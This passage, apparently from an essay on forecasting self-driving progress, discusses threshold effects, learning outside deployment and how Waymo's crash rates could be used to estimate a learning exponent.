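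No single row is enough for a forecast. A short doubling time may only mean that a company has borrowed a lot of money, so it is evidence of a sudden course only if failures per mile are falling too. Thresholds can also make slow improvement look sudden. A truck that improves by 10% a year may take a decade to qualify for a permit and then appear on every motorway within two years. To anticipate that, a forecaster needs to know how far the truck is from meeting the permit standard.

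Forecasters can also track how much systems learn outside deployment. If a newcomer matches Waymo's crash rate on the same streets after a hundredth of the driving, research and simulation are replacing experience from deployment. It then makes more sense to forecast the date of a capability separately from its deployment, and a ban on deployment would slow progress less.

Waymo's expansion could help estimate b. If Waymo meets its target for 2027 and b is 0.3, the extra experience alone should cut failures per mile on streets it already served by about a third between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. If b is 0.5, it should halve them. Better research would add to the drop, so a fall of a third would put b at 0.3 or less. The comparison should use the crash rate for each new quarter, because an average over all 1.1 billion miles would hide much of the change.
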